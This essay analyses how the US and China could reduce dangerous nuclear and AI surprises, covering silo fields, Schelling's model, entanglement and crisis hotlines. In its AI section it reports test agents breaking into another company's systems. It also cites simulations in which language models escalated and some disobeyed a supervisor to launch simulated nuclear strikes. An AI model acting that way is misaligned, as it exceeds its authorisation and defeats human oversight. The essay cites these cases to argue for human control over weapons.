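# How the United States and China can reduce dangerous surprises over nuclear weapons and AI

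## Background: strategic stability and where relations stand

The United States and China can each surprise the other with nuclear weapons and, increasingly, with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021, for example, the public learned from private analysts with satellite pictures that China was digging missile silos on a scale it had not announced. Governments try to make such surprises rarer or less dangerous through hotlines, advance notices, explanations of policy and rules for their own armed forces.

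Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found the first silo field near Yumen, in Gansu province. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction there. Most of the construction had happened since February 2021. The silos were recognizable by the shelters that builders put over each hole. Analysts had already seen the same type of shelter at a Chinese missile training area, with silo parts lying outside. At Yumen the shelters stood about 3 km apart across some 700 square miles. A high-resolution satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so the two researchers needed coarser images, which the company Planet takes almost daily, to see the whole pattern.

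In July, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear arsenals, found a second field of about 110 silos near Hami, 380 km from the first. In August, a US Air Force institute published a probable third in Inner Mongolia. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* put the total under construction at about 250, not counting the third field, compared with the roughly 20 silos China had operated for decades. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, called the construction a "strategic breakout", while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation at Hami.

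American officials had expected China's nuclear stockpile to grow, and in 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that it would at least double within a decade. The photographs could not show how many silos would ever hold a missile. The Federation calculated that China's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which then carried about 185 warheads, could carry 415 if every new silo held a single-warhead missile, and more than 875 if each missile had three warheads. Lewis leaned towards a much lower figure. The layout at Yumen resembled a US plan from the late 1970s to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would never know which ones to hit. Eveleth was neutral on the question.

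The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos, in fields that the Federation of American Scientists says could hold up to 320 launchers. Nobody in Washington had that estimate in 2021, and a planner who has only photographs of the silos must prepare for nearly all of them to be loaded.

### The basic terms

Nuclear specialists use *strategic stability* to mean a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build more weapons (arms-race stability). The silo fields immediately strained arms-race stability, because Republicans in Congress cited them as a reason to modernise the US arsenal faster.

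The silos' effect in a crisis depends on how China operates them. A silo is a fixed target, easy to find by satellite and vulnerable to an accurate missile. A state that fears losing its missiles can hide them among empty silos, or it can plan to *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Launching on warning saves the missiles but leaves very little time to check whether the sensors are right. The Pentagon argued in 2020 that silos at the training area were further evidence that China was moving toward this posture. Launch on warning depends heavily on *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

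China also has a policy of *no first use*, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States makes no such pledge and keeps the option of first use for extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies (Zhao 2026, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*). In principle, a state can combine no first use with launch on warning, because it would launch only if it believed an attack was already under way. But if the alarm were false, that state would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

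*Mutual vulnerability* means that each side could still devastate the other after absorbing a first strike. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, treats it as the key to strategic stability and complains that Washington has never accepted it. Some American experts think the United States has to live with China's ability to retaliate. Others want to reduce that ability, through missile defence among other means, and fear that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would embolden China in a conventional war. In Li's view, growth in the Chinese arsenal helps to restore stability because it makes a disarming strike less feasible. Many in Washington saw the same buildup as a sign that China was abandoning its old restraint. Zhao describes such cases as a security dilemma, in which steps that one side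 takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe.

A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed or unilateral step, such as a notice or a hotline, that makes a state's actions easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. An arms-control limit caps the weapons themselves. If Beijing had announced in early 2020 that it was about to dig silos in Gansu, and roughly what they were for, that would have been a confidence-building measure, and China could still have built every silo. A limit would have capped the number of silos or warheads, and the two sides would have needed to agree on what counted and how to check compliance.

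The announcement is easier to obtain but does less to reassure, since a rival who knows about 250 silos may still feel threatened by them. Openness also carries a risk for the weaker side. Li explains that China long relied on "quantitative ambiguity": an attacker who did not know how many weapons China had could not be confident of destroying them all. A broader term, *stabilising measure*, covers any step that makes a dangerous surprise less likely to happen or to escalate. It includes confidence-building measures and restraints on behaviour, such as a rule that only humans may decide on nuclear use.

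### The nuclear balance in 2026

China provides no official data on its nuclear forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so every figure is an outside estimate. The most detailed public count, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), assigns 601 warheads to China's operational forces and estimates that the country has made, or is making, dozens more for future launchers. The Federation's estimate at the time of the silo discovery was about 350. The US Defense Department expects the total to pass 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026).

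The United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, together about 83 percent of the world total, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. Those totals include retired warheads. Each country's military stockpile, which counts only weapons available for use, has roughly 3,700 to 4,400. China has far fewer warheads on either measure but is adding them faster than any other country.

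The American and Chinese arsenals differ in readiness as well as size. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, most of them American or Russian. China is thought to store most of its warheads away from their launchers. Kristensen and his co-authors say about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, but they consider that number considerably uncertain. If China begins to keep loaded silos on alert, that will affect crisis stability more than adding another hundred warheads to storage would.

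No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (WHMI, *China quietly loads 100 ICBMs*). The treaty never bound China (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), but its expiry removed the ceiling on the American force that Chinese planners worry about.

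President Donald Trump wants a new arms control agreement that includes China. China has long said that the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, must first make substantial cuts. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement in the foreseeable future. Confidence-building measures are therefore a practical option, because they do not require Washington and Beijing to agree on how many weapons each should have.

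### Why AI is on the agenda

Missile silos need shelters, trenches and roads that analysts can count in satellite images, but an AI model can gain a new ability inside an ordinary data centre without any change visible from above. Private firms build the most capable AI systems, so a government may be late to learn what a system on its territory can do or what it has done to someone else's network. These systems also change within months, while diplomatic agreements tend to take years.

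Both militaries are also adopting AI, though outsiders know little about how much they use it in nuclear work. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, published in The News, reports SIPRI's current assessment that AI in nuclear command systems supports tasks such as maintenance and monitoring but makes no launch or targeting decisions. Li reports that many Chinese scholars still worry about accidental escalation. They also worry that a cyberattack on nuclear command and control could lead to a misjudgment and an unintended launch. An AI system that entered such a network without orders could have the same effect, because the side whose network was breached could not quickly tell an accident from preparation for an attack.

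### The 2026 meetings and their formula

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026:

- **14–15 May, Beijing.** Xi introduced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump said afterwards that he had raised "denuclearization".
- **24–25 September, Washington.** The two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
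- **19 November, Shenzhen.** They agreed to draw up an action plan for the May phrase, as Global Times (2026) reported, and joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in a first three-power summit and declaration.

A fourth meeting is due in Miami in December, around the G20 summit.

The phrase "strategic stability", agreed in Beijing, now frames everything the two governments do together, but they mean different things by it. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump meeting charts course for constructive strategic stability in China-U.S. ties* reports that Xi defined it as stability with cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and promises of peace. None of the four parts is about nuclear weapons. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, recounts that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, then tied the phrase to respect for China's "core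 interests" and to the three joint communiqués that underpin the two countries' relations. In this political sense, stability describes the whole relationship, with Taiwan at its centre.

American specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has much incentive to launch a nuclear strike or enter an arms race. In their view, the two governments can discuss it, at least in principle, however bad relations are over Taiwan or trade. A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found the Chinese and American meanings different enough to need separate names, "political stability" for what Chinese leaders have in mind and "nuclear stability" for the classical meaning.

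The split does not fall neatly between the two countries. Li belongs to a school of Chinese technical and military experts who use the nuclear definition, though he concedes that the broader school has more influence among foreign policy practitioners. The White House has hardly used the phrase in the nuclear sense. Its first account of the May talks left the phrase out, according to CNA's *‘Constructive strategic stability’*. The phrase appeared three days later in a fact sheet mostly about trade, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity" and did not mention Taiwan.

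In July, two Chinese commentators objected to the addition. Their Beijing Review article, *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), argued that Washington usually used "fairness" to accuse China of unfair competition and that "reciprocity" meant matching tariffs, so the new wording would reduce a framework for the whole relationship to a list of American trade demands. By September, Beijing had nonetheless accepted both words and added "respect" before them. In Xinhua's version, *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), the relationship would now rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". This looks like a compromise over wording, and each government can still interpret it in its own way.

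The two meanings have already conflicted in practice. In July 2024 China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. That decision is consistent with the political definition, under which Washington had disturbed the relationship that the talks were part of. It makes little sense under the nuclear definition, because such talks are most useful when relations are bad.

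The broad meaning is also useful because it leaves room for AI and gives Chinese officials a reason to meet. Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) places AI, and human control over it, under the formula. China's Defense Ministry described military talks on crisis communication in early November as a discussion of how to deliver on the presidents' consensus. Anyone who wants launch notices or a working hotline in the Shenzhen action plan will probably have to present them the same way, as part of a political bargain that Xi has already endorsed.

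## Deciding which surprises to guard against

Before they choose measures, the two governments need some idea of which surprises could lead to war, and how, because different measures address different surprises. A hotline would not have revealed the silos at Yumen, and advance notice of a missile test would not help with a cyberattack on a radar.

### Schelling's model of surprise attack

The classic account of why surprise is dangerous comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in his RAND Corporation paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar, who can guess this, may shoot first.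 Two states are in the same position whenever striking first gives an advantage, because fear of an attack is then a reason to attack.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much fear it takes. A government counts peace as a cost of 0 and faces these possibilities:

- If it strikes first, it suffers a cost of 60 whatever the other side does, because some enemy weapons will survive and hit back.
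- If it waits and the enemy strikes first, it suffers a cost of 100.
- If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers nothing.

If the government assigns a probability p to an enemy attack, its expected loss from waiting is 100p. Striking first, with its loss of 60, looks better only when p exceeds 0.6, so a government that puts p at 0.25 will wait. But if more accurate missiles let it destroy most of the enemy's weapons on the ground, reducing the loss from striking first to 20, the threshold drops to 0.2. The same government then does better to strike, even though its estimate of p hasn't changed. The enemy can make the same calculation, and so has reason to raise its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

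A measure can therefore help by lowering p, as when a country explains a missile launch in advance. It can also help by shrinking the advantage of going first. If the enemy moved its missiles to submarines that nobody could find, the attacker might lose 90 instead of 20 by striking first, and the threshold would rise to 0.9. Schelling concluded that each side gains when the other's retaliatory weapons are safe. He even suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he argued that such cooperation was compatible with a national military policy.

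Schelling also asked whether fear of attack can compound, with each side attacking because it thinks the other expects it to attack. He found that it does not among calculating players. In his version of the example, each side has a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, neither has enough reason to attack in self-defence, and each can see that the other has no such reason either, so the risk does not rise. If one side's chance exceeds 50 percent, the other attacks to forestall it. The first side expects this and attacks as well, so the risk jumps from its background level to certainty.

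A gradual spiral requires nervous decision-makers or an imperfect warning system. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and instructions that reduce one error increase the other. A more worried government will tell its crews to wait for less evidence, which raises its chance of attacking by mistake. Its rival notices and does the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20 percent, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising.

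China's arsenal is far too small to disarm the United States with a first strike. The more likely danger is that China would launch because of a false alarm. The Pentagon's 2025 report says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within about 90 seconds of its launch and that a command centre can receive the alert within three or four minutes. According to the Heritage Foundation's summary of the report, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, an ability they would need to launch on warning.

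The model has only two players, although Washington and Beijing also watch Russia, and Schelling noted that a state that fears attack from elsewhere has less reason to relax its alert. The players can only strike or wait, whereas real leaders can also disperse their forces or call each other. The model starts from peace, but a nuclear crisis might well grow out of a conventional war over Taiwan. Many leaders would also refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of p. The thresholds therefore can't be used to predict what Trump or Xi would do, but they are useful for checking whether a proposed measure reduces the other side's fear or its incentive to go first.

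Four kinds of surprise between the United States and China could be dangerous: a misread event, the discovery of a hidden capability, a conventional or cyber strike that also damages nuclear command and control, and an AI system that acts without orders or advances so fast that the other side panics.

### A misread event

Schelling quotes a scenario that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described at a press conference. Meteors and electronic interference produce echoes on radar screens. If Soviet bombers took off because of a harmless echo, and American bombers took off as well, the two fleets would notice each other over the Arctic, and each side would mistake the other's precaution for evidence of a real attack.

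Rocket launches are similarly ambiguous today. The Heritage Foundation's *China’s New Weapon Just Upped Global Threat Level* points out that an observer may not know whether a Chinese booster is carrying a satellite or starting an attack.

In these cases the side under suspicion wants to be believed, which makes the problem easier than catching a cheater. But Schelling thought a verbal assurance would rarely be enough, since an attacker would give the same one. The innocent side has to show something about its forces that an attacker could not show without undermining its attack, such as bombers turning back in view of the other side's radar. It would have hours at best to arrange this, so the two sides must work out the procedure beforehand. Notifying the other side before a launch is better still, because it lowers p before any sensor detects anything.

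### A hidden capability

On 27 July 2021 China used a rocket to send a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world. These unpowered craft manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. This one came down in China within two dozen miles of its target. The Pentagon later said it had flown about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes, both records for a Chinese land-attack weapon, according to The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. The Financial Times revealed the test on 16 October and reported that it had surprised American intelligence officials, according to Axios' *Top general* (2021).

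The Chinese missile's route caused as much concern as its speed. Bugos (2021) explains in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* that American early-warning radars are concentrated on the Arctic, the shortest route for a missile from Russia or China. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed a system that could put a warhead briefly into orbit and bring it in from the south, over Antarctica. The Chinese test combined that approach with a vehicle that can change course as it descends.

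China's Foreign Ministry called the test a routine trial of a reusable spacecraft. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the US military, said in CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons* that such weapons "look like a first-use weapon". Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought China was almost certainly worried about a breakthrough in American missile defence and wanted to be sure its retaliation would get through.

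In Schelling's model, if Hyten was right, the weapon makes the balance less stable because a Chinese first strike becomes less risky for China. If Panda was right, it makes the balance more stable because an American first strike becomes riskier for the United States. One test flight could not show which reading was right, since a weapon that avoids warning radars can be used for either a surprise first strike or retaliation. The number China builds would be better evidence, because a surprise first strike on American forces would take a great many of these weapons, while a few might be enough to make retaliation credible.

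General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the test was very close to a "Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Weapons experts told Axios that the comparison was wrong because the technology resembled what the United States had developed for the Space Shuttle in the 1970s. But the news came only months after the discovery of the silo fields, and Admiral Richard of Strategic Command said, in Bugos's account, "I won’t be surprised when another report comes next month." An official who expects a new revelation every month will plan for weapons that nobody has seen yet. An explanation from Beijing before the test could have reduced the guessing, even without technical details.

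### A strike that also hits nuclear command

In a conventional war, each side has good reason to attack the other's radars, satellites and communications, some of which also carry nuclear warnings and orders. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment studies this *entanglement* of nuclear and non-nuclear forces. Carnegie's *Entanglement*, a report with Russian and Chinese contributors, uses the word for three things: missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

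Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, focuses on what he calls "incidental attacks", in which one side strikes a dual-use system purely to win the conventional fight and thereby degrades the other's nuclear command and control. He sees the risk growing because non-nuclear weapons can reach more of these systems, because the systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, and because the United States has cut back on spares to save money. Chinese, Russian and American plans for conventional war also now envisage such attacks.

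A war over Taiwan could produce a dangerous surprise if the United States fired long-range conventional gliders at Chinese bases. Ordinary radars detect these weapons poorly, so China would rely on its early-warning satellites to spot them, although it built those satellites to watch for nuclear missiles. American commanders would then have a sound military reason to blind the satellites. If they did, Chinese leaders could no longer tell whether a nuclear attack was coming, and if they had adopted launch on warning, they might fear that they must fire their missiles or lose them.

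Beijing might also mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Cyber espionage, if misread, could cause the same alarm without destroying anything.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* sees less danger. It observes that the United States and others have struck dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war, and that leaders may leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky. This "deterrence through entanglement" might work, but only if the attacker knows that a target has a nuclear role and believes that the danger outweighs the military gain. The record is also limited, because it includes no major war between two states with large nuclear arsenals.

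Acton first suggests a step that needs no negotiation. Each defence ministry could make a senior official responsible for alerting planners to the problem, so that they avoid some targets and do not assume the worst if the enemy hits one of theirs. He also proposes two cooperative steps, a norm against cyber interference with command systems and a ban on anti-satellite tests above a certain altitude, where the most important warning and communications satellites orbit. Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo, writing in Asia Times during the May 2026 summit, argue that an understanding not to interfere with nuclear command and control would address the most plausible cause of unintended escalation in a regional crisis.

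### An AI system without orders, or an AI advance that frightens a rival

OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had to guess who ordered it.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson explains why it is hard to guess the cause of a crisis. It may begin with a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or with a government's deliberate, accidental or unauthorised use of an AI system. The other state sees only an action and its effects. If it retaliates with its own AI-enabled weapons, that creates more chances of failure.

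Experiments give some reason to worry about what such systems would do with more authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes abruptly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, some of twelve later models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies were role-playing exercises with models that companies have since replaced. The results are a reason to keep launch decisions away from AI, but they do not measure how likely a real incident is.

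A rival's progress in AI can be frightening even when every system works as intended. If one government believed that the other was about to gain a decisive lead, it would have to choose, as in Schelling's model, between accepting some loss by acting now and waiting to see whether the worst happened. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter such bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A serious weakness of this scheme is that governments would have to judge from outside how close a rival's laboratory was to a breakthrough, and a mistake would lead to an attack on a country that had done nothing unusual.

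### How AI could worsen the other surprises, and where it could help

AI speeds up military decisions, which matters most when officers are trying to interpret an ambiguous warning. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, report concern that militaries will put AI into nuclear command and control to react faster, making inadvertent nuclear use more likely. Faster targeting would also raise the risk of incidental attacks. If software recommends hundreds of targets a day, an officer has little time to check whether a relay on the list also carries nuclear orders. The Pentagon is meanwhile bringing conventional and nuclear command closer together. Fujimoto and Benz note that its plan to connect the armed services' networks relies on AI to analyse incoming information and includes integrating nuclear command and control.

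Hidden AI capabilities are hard to find for two reasons, according to Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who replied to Sisson in the same Brookings publication. Software with military uses also runs on civilian networks, and an observer can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. But AI could also make nuclear forces too visible. Plesch and Galileo list wide-area surveillance with AI and precise conventional missiles among the most destabilising developments. Better surveillance could reveal where mobile launchers are hiding. That would reduce the losses the side that had it could expect from striking first, which in the model lowers the threshold.

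Doubt about who carried out an attack would make any of these surprises worse. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a third party could provoke a war between two others through an act that can't be traced with certainty. An AI-assisted intrusion or a fake message from a general would suit that purpose. Kahl therefore proposes that both governments promise not to use AI to imitate each other's official communications and agree on ways to verify a voice or text on a crisis line.

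The strongest argument that AI could help is that it could improve warning of attacks. Schelling's radar crew had to accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, but a system that compares satellite, radar and other data could reduce both errors. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, suggests combining data from different domains to help leaders judge whether an activation signal has a nuclear purpose or is a malfunction. False alarms become less dangerous if governments use the better data to check them for longer, but the gain may disappear if they use it to justify launching sooner. Schelling warned that some improvements in warning could make mistaken attacks more likely.

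### Choosing measures, and the case for some secrecy

It is hard to rank these dangers by multiplying probability by harm because, as Sisson points out, nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities of AI crises. She offers two substitutes, counting the scenarios that analysts can foresee and starting with the technologies closest to deployment. Sun would start with mature systems but keep watching the others in case one matures suddenly.

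Surprises can also be ranked by how much time they leave to respond. A false alarm leaves minutes, while the discovery of a hidden weapon usually leaves months or years for argument before any use, so hidden weapons do more to drive an arms race than to start a war. An incidental attack can happen only after fighting has begun, when it may be too late to explain entanglement. These differences favour early work on misread events, which are also politically the easiest to address because both sides want to avoid them, and on rules for command systems before any crisis over Taiwan.

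One objection to almost every measure that involves openness is that some secrets are stabilising, above all for the side with fewer weapons. Li Bin's "quantitative ambiguity" is an example. Schelling, who took this objection seriously, recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised much of the American B-36 bomber force, then the country's main means of retaliation. A rival who knew only that such things happen could not have exploited the storm, but one with inspectors at the airfields would have known it had a few days to attack safely.

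A government can give notice of what its forces will do without revealing where they are. Kühn and Williams base their proposal for "behavioral arms control" on this distinction. They propose informal commitments that cover actions such as exercises and deployments and don't require counting weapons. A country notified of a missile test knows to expect a launch but doesn't learn where the other missiles are hidden.

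This answers the objection well for misread events, but less completely in other cases. An honest notice of the 2021 glider test would have disclosed a new capability, though American sensors detected the flight anyway. A country that listed the command systems an enemy must not hit would also be showing that enemy what to target. General rules, such as Acton's altitude limit for anti-satellite tests, avoid this problem because neither side has to reveal which of its satellites matter most.

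The table lists the measures that address each kind of surprise. The fourth kind has two rows because a warning about a runaway system would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's deliberate progress.

| Surprise | Case | Measures that address it | What they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread event | Meteors or a space launch mistaken for an attack | Launch notices; a crisis line | Lower the chance each side assigns to an attack |
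| Hidden capability | China's orbital glide-vehicle test, 2021 | Explanations of nuclear forces and policies; notices of tests | Narrow the range of worst-case guesses |
| Strike that also hits nuclear command | Attack on a Chinese early-warning satellite in a war over Taiwan (hypothetical) | Non-interference pledge; limits on anti-satellite tests; restraint in war plans | Reduce the pressure to launch before losing the ability to do so |
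| AI system that acts without orders | Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | AI incident warnings; human control of weapons and of nuclear decisions | Help distinguish an accident from an attack, and make accidents rarer |
| AI advance that a rival fears | Suspected bid for a decisive lead (hypothetical) | Government talks on AI; exchanges on testing and safety | Weaken the case for sabotage or a rushed response |

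## Setting up a crisis line that gets answered

The United States and China already have several crisis lines, which are standing voice or text links between named offices for use in an emergency. The equipment has mostly worked, but Chinese officials have repeatedly declined calls when American officials most wanted to talk. Another line would add little unless Beijing also had reasons to answer.

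| Line | Date | Who talks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents |
| Defence Telephone Link | 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers |
| Annex on military crisis notification | 2015 | The two defence ministries, over the 2008 link |
| Theatre commanders' calls | Agreed 2023, first held 2024 | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and Chinese regional commanders |

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used the leaders' line in May 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons. The 2015 annex to a 2014 memorandum on announcing major military activities set out how the ministries would use their existing link, with no new equipment, to notify each other of a military crisis.

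The calls between theatre commanders are the newest arrangement. China divides its forces among five regional commands, and Washington wanted its Pacific commander to be able to reach the generals whose ships and aircraft meet his own. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China*. Wu's area includes the South China Sea, but a crisis over Taiwan would fall to the Eastern Theatre Command. Its commander, General Yang Zhibin, met Paparo in Canada in August 2026, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The meeting was useful, but it doesn't show that either man could reach the other at any hour.

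In *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, the Chinese security scholar Zhang (2025) concludes that the high-level hotlines have not been effective in crises. Zhang wants officials to use them more often and with less lead time.

### The US–Soviet hotline

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated. Operators encrypted the messages with tapes that each government delivered through its embassy. They sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature.

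The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and US carriers launched aircraft towards it. Soviet officers watching the fleet could have concluded that the United States was joining the war against Soviet-backed Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate.

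The Soviet–American link differed from the US–China lines in two main ways. Its operators were always at their machines, so nobody had to arrange a conversation first. Both governments also kept it running however bad relations became, whereas Beijing has cut off military contact in protest.

### The calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3's 24 crew members made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and Chinese soldiers detained them. American officials called their Chinese contacts for hours, but nobody answered. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. Even he did not get a meeting at the Foreign Ministry until about twelve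 hours after the collision.

By then Chinese leaders were relying on their navy's account that the slow American propeller plane had veered into the fighter. George W. Bush and Jiang had the 1998 line available but did not speak by telephone until July. China released the crew after 11 days, once Washington had written that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

The longest silence began in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters during military exercises. At least four flew over the island, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). In the same week, even as the risk of an accident rose, Beijing cancelled its talks with the Pentagon on defence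 policy and maritime safety, and talks between theatre commanders.

UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* goes further, reporting that Beijing suspended the hotline itself. But China's published list of countermeasures did not mention the telephone link, and the two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November. Even so, the link was of little use if China's minister would not take a call. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spying device, and Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's Defence Ministry refused, later saying that the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

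IRIA's *China and US military leaders meet in Washington for defense talks* quotes a Pentagon complaint that Beijing "denied, canceled or ignored" military contacts for much of two years. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore them in California in November 2023. In December, General CQ Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli. Breaking Defense described the call as the formal end of the standoff. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 after two years of cancellations, according to CNN's *US and Chinese officials met this week at the Pentagon* (2024).

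### Milley's calls

Chinese officers have taken calls when they themselves needed reassurance. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, American intelligence picked up signs that Beijing feared an attack. The South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reported unfounded rumours that the Trump administration was planning to strike islands China claims in the South China Sea. Collin Koh, a researcher in Singapore, told the paper that some Chinese speculated that Trump might provoke an incident to improve his chances of re-election.

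On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called General Li Zuocheng, chief of China's Joint Staff Department, and told him that the United States was not about to attack. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. When the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls later that year, Trump accused Milley of treason. Milley told the Senate that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's office, and that eight officials had listened to the first and eleven to the second.

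By Schelling's reasoning, Milley's word alone should have carried little weight. Woodward and Costa report that Milley also promised to call Li ahead of any attack, a promise that would be hard to believe from any general. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how far the calls reduced its fear. The calls do show that the two militaries could talk frankly at a tense moment, and that Beijing saw some use in talking, since the Chinese side requested the second call.

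The calls are weaker evidence that anyone would answer in an emergency. China asked for the January call on 31 December, so even a conversation that both sides wanted took eight days to arrange. Because of the political reaction, the next chairman may also hesitate to call Beijing for fear of being accused of treason, unless the president has approved the procedure in advance.

### Why Beijing stays silent

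The easier Chinese reason to accommodate is central political control. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces, while the defence minister mostly handles diplomacy. An American defence secretary is in the chain of command and can speak with some authority about what US forces will do. His Chinese counterpart must wait for the leadership to decide what happened and what to say. An officer who answered the call too early might say something his superiors would have to disown.

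This explains the first twelve hours after the EP-3 collision well, but not the silence of 2022 and 2023. Beijing had more than a year to settle on a position in that case, and refusing to answer was its position.

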